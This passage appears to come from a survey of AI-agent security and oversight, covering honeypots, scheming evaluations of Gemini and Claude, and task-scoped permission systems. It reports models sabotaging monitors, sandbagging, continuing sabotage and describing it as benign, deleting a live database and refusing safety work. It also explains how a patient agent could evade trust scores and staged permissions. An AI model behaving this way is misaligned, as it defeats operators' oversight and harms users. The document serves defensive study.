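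*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports a much larger effect with widely used open-source decoys. Across 1,544 attack reports from three models, agents that knew the published signs of these decoys identified 97% of them and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Agents that didn't know the signs identified 19% of the decoys. Both groups saw the signs about equally often, so the difference came from knowing how to interpret them. An operator who installs a standard decoy without changing it should therefore expect an agent that knows the signs to recognise it.

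Decoys run by a language model are harder to spot than simpler, rule-based ones. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) used models to imitate 16 web services and told four attack agents that they might be facing a decoy. The agents recognised the model-run decoys about 24% of the time on average, and the rule-based ones in most cases. They sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-run decoys and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. The attack cost about 3.5 times as much to run as the decoy.

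Those extra requests give the operator time to respond. One of the faster decoys took about 3.3 seconds to answer, and an agent based on Claude Code sent it an average of 83 requests. If the agent sent them one at a time, it would wait about four and a half minutes in total. That might be enough time for a person on duty to respond, but an automatic response doesn't need the delay. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, the system blocked an attacker about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy. Delay is also less useful if the attacker can run many agents at once and leave one of them stuck.

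Suspicion alone that decoys are present may slow an agent down. In remarks at the Black Hat security conference, quoted by Tracebit, OpenAI argued that an agent may hesitate over whether a credential is real or will set off an alarm. As hrbrmstr notes, Tracebit found that a warning about decoys sharply reduced agents' success, but Horizon3's study didn't find the same effect, and the reason for the difference is still unclear.

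Hesitation is useful against an outside attacker because the operator only needs the attack to fail. In the operator's own agent, hesitation keeps a harmful goal hidden, as any other deterrent would.

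## Sabotage opportunities in Google's own code as a test of Gemini

A fake key can catch an agent that tries to steal. AI companies also have to worry about sabotage, because their models now help write and review the code that monitors them. A model could weaken a monitor to reduce oversight without stealing anything. Researchers call this scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not authorise.

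In 2026, Google DeepMind tested three Gemini models for scheming by giving them coding jobs in its real internal code for alignment research. In some jobs, the model reviewed a series of proposed changes to a safety codebase, fixed bugs and suggested improvements. In others, it worked as a coding agent with ordinary developer tools and made additions such as new features. In both kinds of job, the model could edit code that safety depends on, so it could weaken a safeguard while appearing to do normal work. The models worked in a sandbox, and none of their changes reached Google's production systems.

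One review job involved proposed changes to a monitor that looks for scheming, including an upgrade to the model that does the monitoring. A Gemini model with a hidden agenda would have a reason to keep the monitor weak if it realised that the monitor watches models like itself. An aligned model would have no such reason, because sabotage makes the code worse and doesn't help complete the assigned job. By contrast, the shortcuts that OpenAI's model took did help with its task.

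DeepMind calls these tests honeypots, but it planted no weaknesses in the code; the assigned work itself provides the opportunity for sabotage. With a fake key, the operator only has to notice that someone used it. Here, even an honest reviewer has to open and edit the monitor's code, so only a harmful edit sets a saboteur apart, and someone has to judge whether that edit was deliberate. The advantage is that there is no fake object for the model to recognise. Harmful and honest runs can look the same until the harmful edit, so the operator gets no advance warning within the run. The warning is early only because the run takes place in a sandbox, before the operator trusts the model with the same work outside it.

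### How Gemini behaved

No Gemini model schemed when DeepMind gave it the job without extra instructions. The researchers then added prompts that encouraged the model to think about its own situation or to pursue goals more forcefully. They tried ten of these "agency" prompts without giving the model a hidden goal. In these tests, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only under two prompts, both written to make the model more aware of its situation.

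In other runs, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. On every honeypot, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed and committed sabotage more often with hidden goals and agency prompts than in the baseline runs. A clean result is informative only if the test can detect sabotage, and these runs show that the jobs contain usable opportunities and that the graders can recognise at least some sabotage. They don't show that the graders would catch a careful saboteur, since a model acting on a goal from its prompt may be clumsier or more open than one that acquired a goal in training.

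Rates were highest in the jobs involving the scheming monitor, for every model and type of prompt. Random coding errors would probably not cluster where a schemer had the most to gain. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview often ignored the added goals, while 3.1 Pro Preview needed less nudging and was more willing to take risks and role-play. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from their willingness to role-play.

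### Simulated audits and the threatening sentence

DeepMind also ran a broader set of tests with Gram, a system in which an auditor model simulates the user and the working environment for another model. Gram starts from 17 scenarios. Some give the agent a reason to preserve itself or gain power, while others let it finish a legitimate task by sabotaging something in a way the user wouldn't want. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor had instructions to provoke misbehaviour instead of watching.

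The researchers traced most of this to two tendencies. Gemini sometimes recognised that a scenario was fictional and played the misaligned AI that the story seemed to call for. It also pursued assigned goals too hard and ignored limits the user had not stated, a tendency that appeared to grow with capability.

An investigator agent then looked for what set off particular failures. It rebuilds a scenario as a fixed environment, reruns it until the behaviour recurs reliably, and changes parts of it to see which ones affect the behaviour. In one case, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that contained a recommendation to replace Gemini. Removing a threatening sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing descriptions of the agent as powerful and its environment as a sandbox reduced the rate further.

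The sentence therefore accounted for nearly all the sabotage in that scenario. It may have triggered a drive to survive, or the model may have recognised it as the opening of a familiar story about rogue AI. One of the DeepMind researchers argued in a later discussion that oversensitivity to such phrases is effectively a form of misalignment, because nobody can prevent models from ever encountering them. That is a good reason to take the 6.2% seriously. The right remedy still depends on the explanation, since training a model to break character may do little about a real drive to survive.

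### Producing honeypots in bulk

Writing honeypots by hand is slow. *AutoHoney*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, automates the work and places the tests in four production codebases. The researchers gave several frontier models a conflicting goal through instructions, cues in the code or planted documentation. Scheming depended strongly on whether the model had such a goal, how serious the threat to it was and how broad the task was, but urgency had little effect.

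Whether a model had a goal mattered more than what the goal was. Models schemed substantially for environmental causes, for library funding and even to promote mechanical pencils. Training is unlikely to have given any model the goal of promoting mechanical pencils, so these results mostly measure how readily a model will serve a goal that someone gives it, and they aren't evidence that the models have goals of their own. That readiness is still a real risk for a company whose agents read documentation that many people can edit.

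Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, reached a similar result with 400 artificial scenarios and five agents. A stated long-term goal increased scheming more than pressure, hints or the type of monitoring did. They also found that several closed models schemed more when told that only their actions, and not their reasoning, were being monitored. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in a trial run, and because human raters gave the tasks just 2.70 out of 4 for whether an agent could complete them.

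### What a clean or a bad result proves

Bayes' theorem, used earlier to judge alarms, also shows how much an operator should learn from a honeypot. Let *p* be the operator's initial estimate that a model schemes, *s* the chance that a scheming model gets caught committing sabotage somewhere in the tests, and *f* the chance that an honest model appears to do so. After a clean result, the estimate becomes

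$$P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

We can treat apparent sabotage as an alarm and use the earlier formula to update the estimate after seeing it, with *p* as the base rate, *s* as the catch rate and *f* as the false alarm rate.

The figures in the table, including the initial estimate of 5%, are invented. In the second row, a scheming model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, which cuts *s* from 90% to 18%.

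| Test | *s* | *f* | Estimate after apparent sabotage | Estimate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic and clear | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Easy to recognise | 18% | 1% | 49% | 4.2% |
| Realistic but confusing | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |

A clean result barely changes the estimated probability that a model is scheming if schemers usually recognise the test. If honest models often misunderstand the task, apparent sabotage is weak evidence of scheming, though a clean result is still informative. Operators who want to rely on clean results should therefore focus on making the test realistic, while those investigating apparent sabotage should first check the instructions.

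DeepMind regards an unprompted model triggering a honeypot as strong evidence of misalignment. The first row supports that view if honest models rarely make edits that look like sabotage. This is harder to guarantee with real code than with a fake key, because even capable reviewers make honest mistakes.

Even a perfectly realistic test can't rule out rare sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by four Claude models working as research agents inside an AI company, in 297 scenarios. If a model had completed 297 independent runs with no sabotage, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without sabotage.

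A second test by UK AISI shows that a model with a clean record may still continue sabotage that is already under way. The institute started each model partway through a task in which the earlier reasoning and actions already showed an intent to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as more benign than its reasoning implied. A model seldom takes over half-finished sabotage in ordinary work, but this could happen where several agents hand tasks to one another.

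The graders can also miss sabotage that did occur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, measured this at Anthropic by training three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. They mixed these with two harmless versions and gave a human auditor two hours and the output of an automated auditing agent. The auditor classified all five correctly. The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its overall scores and summary covered about 2,100 transcripts, which obscured the incriminating ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide, so catching them is closer to a minimum standard for auditors than to a measure of how well auditors would do against a schemer.

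### When the model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because an agent that expects to get caught may prefer to do nothing, which is also why hiding was worthwhile in the earlier games. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) provides causal evidence for this. Working with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, OpenAI edited models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert behaviour more common, and adding them made it less common.

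Models' awareness of being tested complicates attempts to train scheming away. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason from rules against deception, and the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across the tests. But the trained model also became more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

DeepMind found little evaluation awareness in its honeypots, and most of what it found came from the added goals and agency prompts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher awareness in similar tests, which simulated a research assistant at Anthropic and found no sabotage by four models. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but this is weak evidence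 that it was unaware, because Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning.

Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. To measure the first, they ran ordinary coding jobs through their simulation and asked models which of two runs was simulated. The best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the simulation looked convincing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to pick out because their subject matter was unusually sensitive. They note that suspicion caused by the task is less of a problem if real jobs are equally sensitive, since a model would then have the same doubts in real use.

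DeepMind's researchers offer two explanations for the gap. DeepMind used Google's real internal code, while AISI adapted outside code to resemble a company's internal code, and DeepMind's researchers think Claude models are quicker than Gemini models to suspect a test. DeepMind also counted awareness only when a model mentioned it unprompted. Its researchers expect that asking a model which of two runs is a test would give higher figures, but they treat such figures as an upper bound because the question reveals that one of the runs is a test. In AISI's later round with 297 scenarios, all the models could reliably tell the tests from real use when asked. Using real code is the better design, but "low awareness" in DeepMind's results means only that models seldom said they suspected a test.

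Models sometimes misbehave even when they recognise a test. Gemini sometimes concluded that a scenario was testing its ability to deceive and tried to pass. It was also more likely to scheme when it thought the testers expected it to want to preserve itself. The models in *AutoHoney* usually schemed less when they recognised a test, but some schemed anyway. Removing every run in which a model mentions a test would therefore discard some false positives and some real cover-ups.

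A developer could avoid this problem by showing that a model is unable to scheme. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) built 16 tests of the skills scheming requires, five on getting around oversight and eleven on understanding one's own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by scheming in real use, and none of the models they tested reached a worrying level. But the later models AISI tested could tell its scenarios from real work, which is one of those skills, so this argument will be harder to make for newer models.

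### Ruling out confusion

An edit that weakens a monitor may come from a hidden goal, a misread instruction or a mistake. Gerson and Aditya built more than 20 environments to practise telling such causes apart, and they propose five design principles. The behaviour should have several plausible causes, and it should not be predictable from known habits of models. The user's wishes should have only one reasonable reading. Nothing in the environment should push the model towards the behaviour, and the whole situation should be realistic.

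Their best example of confusion concerns sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Models took an arithmetic test after reading that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would be retrained to remove knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. R1's reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, because the stated aim was to find out whether the model could be deployed. Such a misreading can look like self-preservation. After Gerson and Aditya rewrote the material to make the user's wishes clear, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3.

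The rewrite also moved the consequences somewhere less prominent, under a note that models weren't meant to see them. So besides understanding the task better, the models may have given the threat less weight. Still, they could read that the policy was in force and did the sums properly anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to avoid retraining.

DeepMind's unprompted honeypots do well by these principles. The code is real, the job is clear, and nothing suggests sabotage to the model. The versions with hidden goals deliberately break the rule against nudging, which is acceptable for checking whether the test works but not for judging Gemini's character. The scenario with the threat to wipe the model's weights falls in between. Gerson and Aditya note that current models seldom misbehave consistently without a contrived setup, so investigators often have to choose between a natural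 setting that produces no misbehavior and an artificial one where the cause of the misbehavior is unclear.

### The case against deceiving models

Some of these methods depend on telling models things that aren't true, and it is reasonable to object to doing this habitually. A model that keeps meeting staged emergencies, or learns about them from published research in its training data, has reason to think the next one is staged too. It will then behave well in tests because it thinks it is being tested. It may also treat a real situation as fiction and do things it would otherwise avoid. Operators also need a model to believe what they tell it if they want it to report problems or accept an assurance that reporting them is safe.

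In an incident in July 2026, agents may have treated a real situation as fiction. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. UK AISI could not say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. Its main explanation is that they were trying to complete a hard task, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe no permitted solution existed. Some agents acted this way even with the correct instructions, so it remains unclear how much a belief that the situation was fictional contributed.

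A little evidence suggests that deception also makes models less likely to cooperate. Souly and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. It refused, objecting to tricking models about their situation, and agreed only after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even then. These are single anecdotes, and AISI found almost no refusals of safety research in the newer Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

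The strongest reply is that a good honeypot needs very little deception. DeepMind's unprompted tests used real code and realistic jobs, and the main fact hidden from the model was that its edits would have no effect. Fake threats and invented hidden goals involve much more deception and produce the hardest results to interpret. An operator could reserve them for checking that a test works, and keep them out of any channel where the model has to rely on what the operator tells it, such as the one it uses to report concerns.

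Operators could also tell models that some jobs are tests without saying which, much as companies tell staff that they will send fake phishing emails. Telling them is more honest and would probably deter some sabotage in real work, since any job might be a test. But it would make clean results less informative, because a model that wanted to sabotage the monitor would always have a reason to wait.

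## Permissions granted task by task: IntentCap

A model that waits for the right moment to cause harm still needs access when that moment comes. Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should have only the access its job requires. An agent that never receives a key to the live database can't misuse that key, however well it hides its goal.

Companies usually apply this principle through roles. An accountant gets access to the finance systems and keeps it as long as they hold the job. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, notes that many companies set up agents the same way, with a fixed set of credentials for everything the role might need. Nobody could work out permissions for each task a human employee does, but an agent's tasks arrive as text that a program can read.

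The access an agent needs also changes within a single session. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing a change to deploying it. The agent and its tools stay the same, but its next action can do much more damage. If the agent has had deployment access since the start, the operator gets no signal when it moves to deployment.

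Noyan compared the two approaches using 600 written tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task came with the minimum permissions it required, out of 15, and riskier permissions counted for more. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the access they would have had with every permission switched on. Adding a small language model that predicted permissions from the task description removed 84.4%.

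However, the small model withheld at least one required permission in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it granted unneeded permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a required permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

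### How IntentCap builds a permission

IntentCap is a prototype that controls who or what may decide each detail of a permission. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) introduces it with the example of a user who wants an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue (a problem report) in a named code repository. One PDF contains a hidden instruction to open the issue in an attacker's repository instead. A rule that allows the agent to create issues would not block this, because only the destination is wrong. The agent can also choose the wrong repository without an attacker, if it mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

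IntentCap therefore divides the agent's information into four sources, each of which can fill in only certain parts of a permission:

| Source | What it can decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | goal, files, destinations, approvals | the two PDFs and the named repository |
| Workflow instructions | the procedure | extract, save, report |
| Tool definitions | the form of the call and the credential it uses | how to create an issue |
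| Results seen while working | observed values | the contents of the tables |

The process has five steps:

1. A labeller sorts every input by where it came from. Text of unclear origin, such as a document pasted into the user's message, can't decide anything about access.
2. Another component reads the most the user has authorised from structured parts of the request, such as selected files and named destinations.
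3. A language model proposes a lease, which is a short-lived permission for one operation. In the example, the lease covers one new issue in the named repository and expires after use.
4. An ordinary program, with no AI in it, checks that each part of the lease comes from the right source. The repository's name has to match words in the user's request. The attacker's repository has no match there, so the checker refuses the lease before the agent can act.
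5. Adapters around the tools enforce the lease, and the operating system enforces matching rules on files, programs and network connections. Without the second layer, an agent that can run commands could simply bypass the tools.

If *U* is everything the user authorised, *L* is a lease and *L′* is a lease that the agent passes on for a subtask, the checker requires

$$L' \subseteq L \subseteq U$$

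Nothing the agent reads later can widen its access. The language model in step three may be mistaken or under an attacker's control, but it can only make proposals. The system still depends on the labeller and on the component that reads the user's request, because the checker would accept a lease based on their mistakes.

The checker also works without information about why an agent makes a request. It puts the same limits on an agent that an attacker has hijacked, one that has misread a table and one with a harmful goal of its own.

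### Results with and without restrictions

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and the checker didn't wrongly accept any of them. It allowed all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks against known correct answers. Most of this protection came from keeping the four sources separate. When the researchers merged all four into one, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. In three versions that merged only two sources, it accepted between 43% and 50%.

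IntentCap wrongly blocked none of 3,813 actions, which is a good result, but the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as 0.08% per action. At that rate, if errors were independent, nearly 8% of harmless 100-action sessions would include a wrong refusal. The events were recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the checker and no agent could look for a way around a refusal. Zheng and colleagues left three things for future work: live attacks, attacks on the labeller and the delay that IntentCap adds.

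Tests of related systems suggest that enforcement itself is fast. *ActPlane* (2026) describes the software that IntentCap uses at the operating-system level. With 32 rules active, this software slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% and a heavy computing job by 6.5%. Writing IntentCap's leases with a language model probably takes much longer.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, tested a similar system on working agents. An agent has to state a purpose for every tool call, and a program outside the model issues a short-lived permission if the call fits a written policy. The tests used hidden instructions to hijack the agents:

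| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

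Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the main drawback is failed tasks. These figures come from a single run of each test, with policies that the researchers wrote by hand for a known set of tools and tasks. A company whose agents do thousands of different jobs would find such policies much harder to write.

### A refused request as a warning

Narrow permissions also help an observer. If the coding agent from the earlier example can use only the repository, the configuration file, the package mirror and the tests, the system refuses its request to open the vault. The operator learns of the attempt, and the agent doesn't get the key. With access to everything, the agent would succeed, and someone would have to work out what that entry in the log meant.

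Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao log every refusal with its exact reason and use it to lower the agent's trust score. The score *t* starts at 0.8 and changes as follows:

$$t' = 0.7\,t \ \text{ after a refusal or other anomaly}, \qquad t' = t + 0.01(1-t) \ \text{ after a normal action}$$

Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. After the second, the agent can no longer change anything, and after the third it goes into a sandbox. In the sample banking policy, sending money requires a score of 0.8, so a single refusal at the start would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions.

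But honest agents run into refusals too. Agents are built to look for another route when someone denies them a permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a second model reviews each action and can block it. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action.

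If 10% of honest sessions include a refused request and one session in 10,000 is harmful, only about one in 1,000 sessions with a refusal is harmful, even if every harmful session includes one. Refusals are therefore too common to treat as evidence of bad intent on their own. What the agent asked for matters much more. A request for a neighbouring folder usually means that the permission was too narrow, but a request for another team's database key is hard to explain that way. The operator also has to know which agent and task made the request, which is difficult when several jobs share a credential, as in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

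Training can reduce false alarms from honest agents. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to complete tasks without using unnecessary access. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the rate of excess-access errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend using this training alongside permission checks. However, a model that has learned not to ask for unnecessary access could still have a harmful goal, and it would then give less warning.

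### Reading, writing to a copy and changing the live system

Staged permissions apply the same idea to the parts of a single job. For example, an agent has to correct badly formatted postcodes in a customer database:

| Stage | What the agent can do | Normal next request | Request that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | read the address table | a copy to work on | payment records or passwords |
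| Write to a copy | change a copy of that table | permission to apply the tested change | live access before testing anything, or an outside connection |
| Change the live system | run the tested change once, on the postcode column | none, because the job is finished | another table, or a second run |

A request for payment records at the first stage reveals an interest the task doesn't explain, before the agent has changed anything. But an agent that wants to steal addresses already has them, so the first clear sign will be an attempt to send them out.

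The operator learns more from the copy, which shows what the agent does as well as what it asks for. If its script corrects the postcodes but also changes where some customers' parcels go, that second change shows up in the copy, where it does no harm. At the last stage, if the approval covers only one exact command, a harmful agent has to ask for something other than the tested change.

An agent that has full access from the start and wants to delete the payment records can finish the whole job before deleting them. Its first distinguishing action is then the deletion, so the lead time is zero. With staged permissions, it must first request access to the payment table, which gives at least one step of warning, and refusing the request prevents the deletion. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a configuration that let the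 agent write to live data during development work.

Granting permissions in stages doesn't help much when an agent can do harm using only the permissions its task requires. An agent that redirects one customer's parcels by changing a postcode needs the same access as an honest one. Someone has to check the change itself, and one altered postcode among thousands is easy to miss.

### Good behaviour until the last stage

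If good work earns access, a harmful agent can do honest work at the first two stages and wait for the third, so a clean record is weak evidence that an agent is harmless. In the previous section's formula, *s* is zero for an agent that never misbehaves before the last stage, because it has no chance of getting caught earlier. Suppose the operator initially thought there was a 5% chance the agent was scheming. If a schemer would always wait, a thousand clean sessions at the first two stages should leave that estimate at 5%. Those sessions do show that the agent is competent, and they may rule out an impatient schemer.

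Trust scores have the same weakness. In AgentCap, 100 normal actions raise an agent's score from the initial 0.8 to about 0.93, after which it takes four anomalies in a row to send the agent to a sandbox. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy under which agents gain access more slowly than they lose it. A patient agent can still build a good record under this policy, but it takes longer.

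Zhang and Zhang argue that performance should be able to move an agent's access up only as far as a fixed ceiling. If the system proposes access $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time *t*, and the user set the ceiling *B* at the start, the agent receives only what lies in both:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Only the user can raise *B*. The paper points out that the agent often produces the evidence for its own promotion, such as test results and a history of completed tasks. An operator who wants stronger protection than the ceiling gives has to rely on evidence the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature. The paper proves that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if the monitor sees every relevant action and correctly bounds its effects, but doesn't test how often a ceiling would interrupt useful work.

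The operator still has to decide how much damage the last stage should allow. In the payoff example from the section on hidden goals, getting caught cost the agent 5 and prevented the harm. If the operator catches the agent with probability *p*, harm worth *v* to the agent is worth attempting only if

$$v(1-p) - 5p > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad v > \frac{5p}{1-p}$$

With a catch rate of 20%, the limit is 1.25, well below the 10 that full access to the live system is worth. The operator could instead split the update into eight batches worth 1.25 each, and have someone outside the agent's control check each batch before allowing the next. The agent then expects no gain from a single attempt or a series of them.

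| | One grant worth 10 | Eight grants worth 1.25 each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching an agent that attacks every time | 20% | 83% |
| Expected harm before it is caught or finishes | 8 | about 4.2 |

Smaller grants therefore help even against an agent that doesn't mind getting caught. The figures depend on the checks being independent, which is optimistic if the agent has found something the reviewer always overlooks. Eight checks also take more time than one. Some harm can't be split up, since an agent can leak a key or delete the only backup in one action. For those actions, the operator has to raise the catch rate or withhold the permission.

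### Finding access that a skill doesn't need

Some of an agent's unnecessary actions come from add-ons such as skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for doing a particular kind of job. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that tracks a user's working sessions and charts them. Its instructions also have the agent collect details of the user's computer and command history and send them to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

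SkillScope looks for such actions before anyone uses the skill. It maps the steps in the instructions and scripts, writes realistic tasks that would trigger the suspicious ones, and runs each task with and without the suspicious action. The action is excessive for that task if the user's request didn't authorise it, or if the job still succeeds without it. The same action can be fine for one task and excessive for another. For example, sending the report out is legitimate if the user asked for that.

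On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged six of the 100 without. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or 9.6%, and in a manually checked sample, about 94% of the flags were correct. An honest agent that follows the deep-work skill looks the same in the log as one that is stealing, so removing excessive actions from skills prevents some false alarms.

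Wu and colleagues also rewrite the skills so that an excessive action runs only when the task calls for it. This cut cases by 88.6%, from 472 to 54, and all 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When they deleted the actions instead, only 144 of the 249 tasks worked, so an operator who removes access without regard to the task can expect many legitimate tasks to fail.

Unlike IntentCap, SkillScope leaves the agent's own model to decide whether the condition for an action holds. That works for an honest agent that would otherwise follow bad instructions, but an agent with a harmful goal could ignore the condition. SkillScope can therefore reduce the noise around a permission system but can't replace the system.

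### Matching access to a running estimate of trust

IntentCap derives a permission from the task. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, propose adjusting permissions to how trustworthy the agent appears at that moment. They define a safety margin as

$$\text{SMR} = \frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P}$$

where $T_B$ is trust in the information the agent is working from, $T_I$ is trust in its plan and $R_P$ is the damage the action could do. If the ratio is high, the action runs. If it is in the middle, a person decides. If it is low, the system refuses the action and raises an alarm.

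For example, suppose that the middle range runs from 1 to 2 and that the database agent starts with scores of 0.9 for both its information and its plan. It then reads an untrusted web page, which lowers the first score to 0.5:

| Action | Risk | Ratio before the web page | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the address table | 0.2 | 4.05, runs | 2.25, runs |
| Write to a copy | 0.3 | 2.7, runs | 1.5, asks a person |
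| Change the live system | 0.6 | 1.35, asks a person | 0.75, refuses and raises an alarm |

This is a sensible response to hijacking, where an operator can often see that the agent has read something untrusted. It works less well against an agent with its own harmful goal, which can avoid untrusted information and keep its plans ordinary until the end. The method also needs numbers for trust and risk, and a small error in them can turn a refusal into a request for approval. Wang and colleagues found no adaptive screening of this kind in the 21 agent systems they examined.

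Shi and colleagues also argue that fixed permissions are bound to fail. They prove that no program can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever try to break a given set of permissions. But a permission system doesn't have to predict this, since it can refuse the action when the agent attempts it. The more serious problem with fixed permissions is that they leave agents with much more access than they need, as Noyan measured.

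### Interruptions and habitual approval

When a permission is too narrow, the usual solution is to ask the user, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

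The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic used these results to promote auto mode. Even so, the drop during the session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the limit on the value of a grant in the payoff example falls from 1.25 to about 0.8. A person's approval at the last stage may therefore give an operator very little protection.

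Many people avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. Wang and colleagues note that such clicks keep widening an agent's access, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

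In a study of 113 people outside the software industry, letting people set rules in advance protected them less than asking them to approve each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the user, people blocked 53.9%. People who wrote their own rules blocked 39.6%.

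The rules failed mainly because they rarely determined whether an action was allowed. Participants chose "ask me" for 81% of them, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the total time, including the time to write the rules, didn't fall reliably. The comparison is less certain because Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment. People did much better in this study than in Anthropic's, probably because they saw only 18 prompts and each one described the action's consequences in plain language.

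Fewer, clearer requests therefore make better use of people's attention. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, and temporary access, with a person's approval where appropriate, for high-stakes work. In the database example, the agent could read and change the copy freely and would ask for permission only before the live update. *Options, Not Clicks* tested "Always Allow" choices limited to one area, such as a single folder. People chose limited permissions like these 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts.

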